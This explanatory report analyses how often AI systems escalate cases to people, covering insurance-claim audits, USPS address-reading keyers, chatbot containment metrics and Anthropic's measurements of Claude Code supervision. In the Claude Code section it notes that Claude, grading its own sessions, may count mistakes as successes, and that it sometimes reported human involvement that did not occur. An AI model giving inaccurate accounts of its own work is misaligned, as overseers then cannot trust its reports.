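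Saketos and colleagues measured this effect on mathematics and medical questions. Their system grouped a language model's answers by how many of 20 attempts agreed, and learned each group's accuracy from reviews. When it used the plain observed accuracy, the results depended heavily on luck. Over 100 runs with one small model, the escalation rate ranged from 15% to 31%. The system did worse than a policy that knew the true accuracies, by the equivalent of between 11 and 10,658 errors per 100,000 questions. The runs with the lowest escalation rates tended to do worst.

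The remedy is to use the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. After five right answers out of five, the ordinary 95% lower bound is only 55%, so reviews continue. With a 90% threshold, the office would need 29 right answers in a row before automating that kind of claim. The algorithm is stricter and would require 133 in a row for a run of 100,000 questions with no queue. This caution leads to extra reviews, and at the halfway point the algorithm was still escalating some groups of answers that the best policy would have accepted.

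Confident mistakes are a related problem. On the medical questions, one model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its attempts agreed. A system that treated the level of agreement as the chance of being right, and never updated that estimate, had extra losses equal to about 2,600 errors per 100,000 questions. The best version that learned from reviews reduced this to about 40. These simulations used the datasets' correct answers instead of a reviewer's judgement, so they leave out the effect of reviewer mistakes on learning.

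Reviewers who are right on 85% of 1,500 claims supply 225 wrong labels. If the mistakes are random, a model trained on many claims may average them out, but consistent mistakes do more harm. Suppose the reviewers wrongly refuse all 100 valid claims that have handwritten receipts. A model trained on these decisions learns to refuse such claims with high confidence. Its decisions always match the reviewers', so its measured accuracy on these claims is 100% and the router stops escalating them to a person. The escalation rate falls by one percentage point, but the 100 errors remain.

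Keswani and colleagues simulated a loop with two artificial experts, each reliable on only one of two groups of cases. When the system pooled their answers without considering who knew what, its accuracy was 60%. In one run that started with a rough indication of which expert suited which group, accuracy was 92%. An office could get a similar benefit by having its best-informed reviewer answer the training cases.

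### Auditing automated cases

The direct remedy for missing labels is an audit, in which a person checks a random sample of the automated cases, however confident the model was. If the office audits 400 claims and finds 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 3%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 1.3% and 4.7%. At $5 a review, the audit costs $2,000. Halving the margin would take 1,600 audits and cost $8,000.

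The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of cases, so auditing a large system takes relatively little work for its size. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) says that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or one for every 4 million monthly posts. A random sample of 400 posts would give Facebook the same margin as the claims office. If harmful posts are rare, though, a sample that small may contain none, and Facebook would need a much larger one to measure how many it misses.

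A sample of all automated claims may not show why the escalation rate fell. Among the 9,400 automated claims, the error rate would be 3.5% if the model had improved and 5.6% if the manager had only lowered the threshold. A sample of 400 would contain about 14 errors in the first case and 23 in the second, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Sampling 100 of the 900 newly automated claims would distinguish the two cases better, and it costs only $500. That sample should contain about 8 errors if the model improved and 30 if it didn't. The office can therefore audit most heavily where the system has just changed and keep a smaller sample elsewhere.

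When the office combines samples taken at different rates, it has to weight them. If it audits one in nine newly automated claims and one in 50 older ones, each audited claim counts as nine claims in the overall error rate if it is newly automated and as 50 if it is older. The same weights can correct the training data, which would otherwise consist mostly of hard claims.

Auditors make mistakes too. On group A, the model is wrong on 1% of claims and the reviewer on 3%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 3.9% of claims, and the reviewer is wrong in three-quarters of those disagreements. An office that counted every disagreement as a model error would overestimate the model's error rate about fourfold. A second check, such as a call to the garage, should settle each disagreement before the office counts it as a model error. Auditors should also decide before they see the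 model's answer, so that it doesn't sway them. Even then, they may miss errors they share with the model.

Complaints are a poor substitute for audits because a customer may appeal when the office refuses a valid claim but will stay quiet when it pays a false one.

Lykouris and Weng object to reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling, because the number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty keep changing. Their algorithm sends a post to be labelled when it has too little evidence to decide whether to keep or remove posts of that type. These posts go to the front of the queue, but only one at a time. This should use reviewers' time better than a fixed quota. But the method assumes that each type of post stays as harmful, on average, as it was at the start, so a platform would still need some random audits to notice a change.

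### Detecting drift and raising the threshold again

A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong later. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraudsters adapt to the system that catches them, and reviewers change as they learn or revise their views. Some changes appear without labels, as a jump in unfamiliar claims or a shift in the model's confidence scores, but only audits or later losses will reveal a fraud that imitates ordinary paperwork.

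Suppose a larger office audits 100 automated claims every week, usually finds about three errors, and investigates whenever it finds eight or more. With a true error rate of 3%, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every two years. If the rate doubled to 6%, about a quarter of the weekly audits would trigger one, so the office would take about a month, on average, to notice. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

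Audits matter more as the model improves, because ordinary use produces fewer labels for a better model. Halfway through one of Saketos and colleagues' tests on school mathematics problems, the system had 2,649 reviewed answers from the stronger of two models and 9,901 from the weaker, so it had less evidence about the accuracy of the model it relied on more.

The cost rule also determines when a kind of case should go back to reviewers. The reviewer is right on 95% of group B, and reviews are worthwhile only when the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the model's by more than 10 percentage points, so that group should go back to reviewers when the model's accuracy on it drops below 85%. It is sensible to raise a threshold quickly and lower it slowly, because raising it by mistake leads to some unnecessary reviews that supply the labels needed to reveal the mistake, while lowering it by mistake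 cuts off those labels.

A higher threshold doesn't help when the model makes its new mistakes with 99% confidence. The router then has to escalate every claim of the affected kind, such as all claims from one garage, until the office retrains the model.

Escalation rates may also fall because the reviewer has become less accurate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a router that uses the accuracy of an expert's recent decisions to choose which cases to send. It can send fewer when, for example, fatigue makes mistakes more likely. In tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech, it adapted to such changes better than earlier methods. A lower escalation rate can therefore be the right response to a tired reviewer. But the router needs to know whether recent decisions were right, and a claims office may wait months to find out.

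### What keeps the rate above zero

More data can't remove all uncertainty. In Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation, the AI can learn from reviews how often posts of one type are harmful, but not which of those posts are harmful. A person who understands the context can tell the harmful posts from the harmless ones, so posts of this type remain worth reviewing.

The same thing happened in Keswani and colleagues' simulation. The model learned to decide about 80% of one group of cases itself. In the other group, the information the model could use was unrelated to the right answers, so an expert kept making most of the decisions. Redesigning the process can sometimes supply the missing information, as the invoice check did for the claims office, but more training on the old forms would not.

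New kinds of case also keep arriving, and some customers will insist on speaking to a person. Laws or contracts may require a human decision however accurate the model is. Audits also set a minimum level of human review. If people audit 400 of 10,000 claims, they look at 4% of them even if the router escalates nothing.

The best escalation rate for the router can still be zero. When Saketos and colleagues set the penalty for a review higher than the penalty for an error, the best policy escalated no cases, even though the model was right only 68% of the time.

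### Who pays for reviews and who pays for errors

A firm may choose the wrong threshold even when it knows how accurate its model is. It pays for reviews in this month's wages, but errors may surface a year later or affect customers who never complain, so the errors have less influence on its decision.

Suppose only $20 of the $50 cost of each error comes out of the claims manager's budget. Automating all of group C saves $7,500 in reviews and adds 225 errors, which cost the manager $4,500. The manager's budget improves by $3,000, although the office and its customers together lose $3,750. A target for the escalation rate, or a supplier's fee for every case closed without a person, would create the same incentive.

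A manager may set the threshold too high if they expect more blame for a machine's mistake than for a person's, especially when no one looked at the case. Suppose the manager treats each model error as a $200 loss, while a reviewer's error still counts as $50. Leaving a group B claim to the model then seems to cost $16 on average, and reviewing it $7.50, so the manager escalates all of group B. The escalation rate rises to 40%, although the extra reviews cost the office more than the errors they prevent.

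Which pressure is stronger probably depends on who can see the errors. One visible disaster may make a hospital too cautious, while thousands of small wrong refusals may have no effect on an insurer. Audits can reduce both distortions by letting managers compare the estimated errors with the cost of reviews. If an audit estimated a 3% error rate on 9,400 automated claims, the manager's monthly or yearly accounts would show about 282 errors, worth $14,100, long before most of them were discovered. The firm also has to charge that amount to the budget that gains from fewer reviews, or the manager can ignore it.

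## Escalation rates measured over time

The longest record of a falling escalation rate comes from the US Postal Service (USPS). When its machines can't read the address on a piece of mail, they send a picture of the address to a worker at a remote encoding centre. The worker, called a keyer, types in enough of the address for the machines to print a barcode and sort the item. Each picture is a case escalated to a person, and USPS and its auditors have counted them since the 1990s.

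### Unreadable addresses in the American post

A machine first tries to read every address. If it fails, a second system, the remote computer reader, spends longer on the image. A person called a keyer sees only the addresses that both systems failed to read. The keyer's screen often shows the part that the second system recognised, which saves keystrokes, according to USPS's *Postal Operations*.

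When USPS chose to hire contractors for this work in 1991, it expected better machines to eventually make keyers unnecessary. By 1995 it had dropped that expectation. GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), an audit for the US Congress, described plans for up to 75 centres with no end date. The auditors estimated that USPS would eventually need at least 17,000 keyers to handle about 23 billion images a year. USPS opened 55 centres, and the work peaked within about two years of the audit.

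| Year | Images sent to keyers | Share of all mail | Centres open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 19 billion | about 10% | 55 |
| 2012 | 2.4 billion | 1.5% | 2 |
| 2015 | 2 billion | – | 1 |
| 2021 | about 1.7 billion | – | 1 |
| 2024 | about 0.84 billion | about 0.7% | 1 |

The first two rows come from *Where Mail With Illegible Addresses Goes to Be Read* (2013), a New York Times report, and the third from The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). The last two rows are daily averages multiplied by 365. The Postal Record (2022), a letter carriers' union magazine, gives 4.7 million images a day for 2021, and USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) gives 2.3 million for 2024. The share in the last row uses the 116.2 billion items of mail that USPS's *Postal Facts* reports for 2023.

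The starting figure is uncertain. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the Remote Encoding Center Network Consolidation Process* (2008) puts the volume at over 24 billion images a year by 1997, which would make the fall steeper.

#### Less mail and less handwriting

Americans now send less mail, which explains some of the fall in images sent to keyers. If 19 billion images were 10% of the mail in 1997, the total was about 190 billion items, compared with 116 billion in 2023. But if machines still failed on 10% of the mail, keyers would have received about 11.6 billion images in 2024, nearly 14 times the actual number.

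First-Class Mail, which includes personal letters, shrank faster than total mail volume. According to USPS's *First-Class Mail Volume Since 1926*, it fell from 99.7 billion items in 1997 to 44.4 billion in 2024. Keyers received 19 images for every 100 First-Class items in 1997 and about 2 in 2024. By this measure, the rate still fell tenfold.

The remaining mail may also be easier to read, because people write fewer addresses by hand. USPS names this as a cause, alongside better machines. In 2013 the machines could read nearly 98% of handwritten addresses and 99.5% of printed ones, so even if every item had been handwritten, they would have failed on little more than 2%. The decline of handwriting therefore can't explain most of the fall from 10% to 1.5%, unless handwriting had also become much neater.

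A change in how much of the mail was handwritten could explain the later fall from 1.5% to 0.7%. At the 2013 read rates, the share of unread mail could be anywhere from 0.5% to about 2%, depending only on the share that was handwritten.

Read rates for handwriting alone are evidence that the machines improved in the early years. Brian Tanton of Lockheed Martin, which supplied the remote computer reader, wrote in Mailing Systems Technology that the reader could handle 2% of handwritten addresses in 1995, 23% in 1997, 52% in 1998 and 89% some years later. These are the supplier's own figures, but handwriting can't have changed enough in a year or so to explain the jump from 23% to 52%.

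#### Whether the machines guessed more

A machine also reads more addresses if its owner lets it accept less certain readings. USPS had a financial reason to allow this. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* describes one upgrade whose main benefit was reducing the need for keyers. Lockheed Martin and its partner had a reason too, since their contract gave them a share of the savings.

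Tests of new software measured errors as well as read rates. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* describes a plan to collect a million pictures of handwritten mail from at least 120 of the 251 sites that had the remote computer reader. Running each version of the software on all the pictures would show how many addresses it could read. Measuring its error rate also required someone to establish the right address for each picture, which was so expensive that the testers planned to do it only for a smaller sample. Checking this sample is much like the audits a claims office would need, except that it took place before the software went into use.

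Without error rates to match the yearly counts of images, we can't rule out that riskier readings by the machines contributed to the fall. They are unlikely to be the main cause, because machines that could read only 2% of handwritten addresses could hardly have reached 89% by guessing. The misdirected letters would have cost USPS more than the keyers did.

The keyers' own accuracy is even harder to trace. In 1995, USPS had a programme for measuring errors at contractor-run centres but wasn't using it at the centres staffed by its own employees. By 2022, the last centre was testing keyers twice a week on speed and accuracy.

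#### The work that remained

As the machines improved, the keyers' cases became harder. Barbara Batin, who ran the centre in Salt Lake City, told the Times in 2013, "We get the worst of the worst." In earlier years, many of the letters sent to keyers were fairly legible, but the machines couldn't yet read them. Keyers were expected to handle about 1,200 images an hour in 2013, and the average was 879 in 2022. If the two figures are comparable, each review took about a third longer in 2022. Harder images probably explain part of this, though the kinds of mail also changed.

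USPS kept giving its keyers new kinds of case. They started on large envelopes in 2002 and parcels in 2004, and later took on change-of-address forms. In 2016 the machines could read 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages. Although the number of centres fell from two to one, the remaining centre, in Salt Lake City, grew from more than 700 workers in 2013 to more than 1,600 by early 2016, partly because it took over work from the centre that closed in Wichita. It had about 730 employees in 2024.

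The number of keyers is an imperfect measure too. Between 1999 and 2007 it fell about 81%, from 30,200 to fewer than 6,000, while the network's operating costs fell only 41%, from $406.9 million to $240.2 million. The keyer counts in the auditors' charts are for December, the busiest month, so they may exaggerate how much work disappeared over a whole year.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. At one plant in Utah, machines process about 3 million letters a day and about 75,000 need a keyer, according to CBS News' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*. That is 2.5%, more than three times the national 0.7%. The national figure is a share of all mail, including large amounts that never pass through the remote computer reader. Tanton put the reader's workload at about 47 billion items a year, well under half of all mail.

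Batin told The Postal Record that representatives of Canada Post came to see how the keyers worked, decided against the method and required customers to print their addresses instead. Redesigning the process in this way, like adding an invoice number to a claim form, reduces escalations without a better model.

The first centre was supposed to operate for ten years, but it reached its thirtieth anniversary in 2024. The most accurate forecast may have come from John Rapp, a USPS vice president, in 1999. He expected more centres to close but thought there might always be some mail that computers couldn't read (Route Fifty, *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*, 1999).

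### Contained and resolved cases

A letter with an unreadable address stays in the building until someone deals with it, so USPS can't lower its escalation rate by delaying letters. The keyers still can't resolve every case. An envelope that a child has addressed only to "Grandma", for example, lacks the information anyone would need to deliver it.

Customer service cases often end without being solved or handed to a person. Companies call a conversation "contained" if it ends without reaching a member of staff, and "resolved" if it solves the customer's problem. A contained conversation may be unresolved because the customer lost patience, believed a wrong answer, couldn't find the button to reach a person, or phoned instead.

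Suppose a company's chatbot has 10,000 conversations in each of two years. Before the second year, the company moves the option to speak to a person behind several extra menus. In both years, staff solve 90% of the problems that reach them.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that reach a person | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Contained conversations | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| Problems the chatbot solves | 4,800 | 5,000 |
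| Problems staff solve | 3,600 | 2,250 |
| Problems solved in total | 8,400 | 7,250 |

The containment rate rises from 60% to 75% and the chatbot solves slightly more problems, but the number of customers left without a solution rises from 1,600 to 2,750. Only 200 of the 1,500 extra contained conversations ended with the problem solved. If the company restored the old menu, its escalation rate would go back up and its service would improve. A firm that brings people back therefore hasn't necessarily found that its model is getting worse.

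Measuring escalations per conversation can hide a chatbot's failures. If a customer gives up on two chats and reaches a person on the third, all about the same problem, the company records three conversations and one escalation, a rate of 33%. The rate per problem is 100%, because the only problem needed a person. More chatbot failures can even lower the rate per conversation if frustrated customers keep starting new chats.

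Many firms could link a customer's chats, emails and calls, and count a problem as solved if the customer doesn't return within, say, a week. This would catch people who phone after a useless chat but miss those who give up. In the second year of the example, if 1,000 of the 2,500 customers whose problems weren't solved in contained conversations phone within the week, the company would count 6,500 of its 7,500 contained conversations as resolved, or 87%. Only 5,000, or 67%, actually were.

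Surveying customers avoids this error but introduces another, because those who answer may differ from those who don't. A better check is to audit a random sample of contained conversations, for example by finding out whether the refund arrived. Auditing 400 a year would detect the change in the example, where the share of contained conversations that solved the problem fell from 80% to 67%.

### Coding agents

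More recent figures are available for software agents, but they cover months instead of decades. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. A user can switch on automatic approval for everything, interrupt the agent while it works, or answer questions it stops to ask.

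#### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that employees simply became careless, because fewer interventions alone should have led to more failures.

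Several other explanations remain. The model and the software around it both improved, and employees had five months to learn to give better instructions. Sessions may also have become shorter, which would lower the number of interventions per session even if the rate per action stayed the same. For example, 5.4 interventions in 18 actions is the same rate as 3.3 in 11. The success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, whereas the interventions are an average per session, so the two figures may describe quite different work.

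The measure of success is also weak. Claude sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged whether each task had succeeded, so mistakes it can't recognise in its own work could count as successes. A doubled success rate could also mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. In the first case the agent would still fail at most of the hardest tasks, and fewer interventions would not be a good sign.

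#### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic compared users outside the company by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Full automatic approval lets the agent act without waiting for permission, however risky or uncertain the action is. This in effect sets the threshold for these approvals to zero, though the agent may still stop to ask a question.

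This series tracks users by the number of sessions they have completed, not by date, so it doesn't show that Claude Code users as a whole manually approved less in January than in October. It may not show that individuals changed, either. Suppose that of 100 new users, 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If all of the 20 stay but only 28 of the 80 do, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 42% without anyone changing a setting. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, which is plausible, but it adds that some people may only be adjusting the default settings to their preferences.

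Interruptions also rose with experience. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops.) Anthropic argues that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favorable, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

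People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000, they stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct the agent 32% of the time, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

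The agent also hands back control by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). Counting only human interruptions would leave out these stops. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and the study didn't test whether the answers improved the work.

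#### Longer runs and less supervision of hard tasks

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as evidence that better models weren't the only cause. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled and people came back from holiday with different work. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the change affected a tiny share of use.

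Figures from Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, cover a single period, so they don't show change over time. A person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones, whereas a router would normally send people the difficult cases. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring the harder tasks. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none.

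All of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which sells the product it studied. Most of it concerns software, where people can check code by running it. Anthropic notes that trust may grow more slowly in fields such as law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. The evidence also covers only late 2025 to early 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones people were using.

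Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats in a new approval mode at their own company, Cursor, led to an interruption. But the earlier figure they offer for comparison, roughly 40% at some business customers, counts blocked actions instead of chats.

### The series side by side

Only the figures for Anthropic's own staff come with a quality measure from the same months, and that measure relies on the model's assessment of its own work.

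| What is counted | Start | End | Quality measured alongside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sent to USPS keyers | 19 billion (1997) | about 0.84 billion (2024) | No yearly error rate; separate tests of new software |
| Share of all US mail sent to keyers | about 10% (1997) | about 0.7% (2024) | As above |
| Handwritten addresses the remote computer reader could read | 2% (1995) | 89% (about ten years later) | As above |
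| Interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) | Success on the hardest tasks, judged by Claude |
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions' experience) | over 40% (750 sessions) | No |
| Claude Code turns that users interrupt | 5% (about 10 sessions' experience) | about 9% (more experienced users) | No |
| Length of the longest Claude Code turns (99.9th percentile) | under 25 minutes (October 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026) | No |
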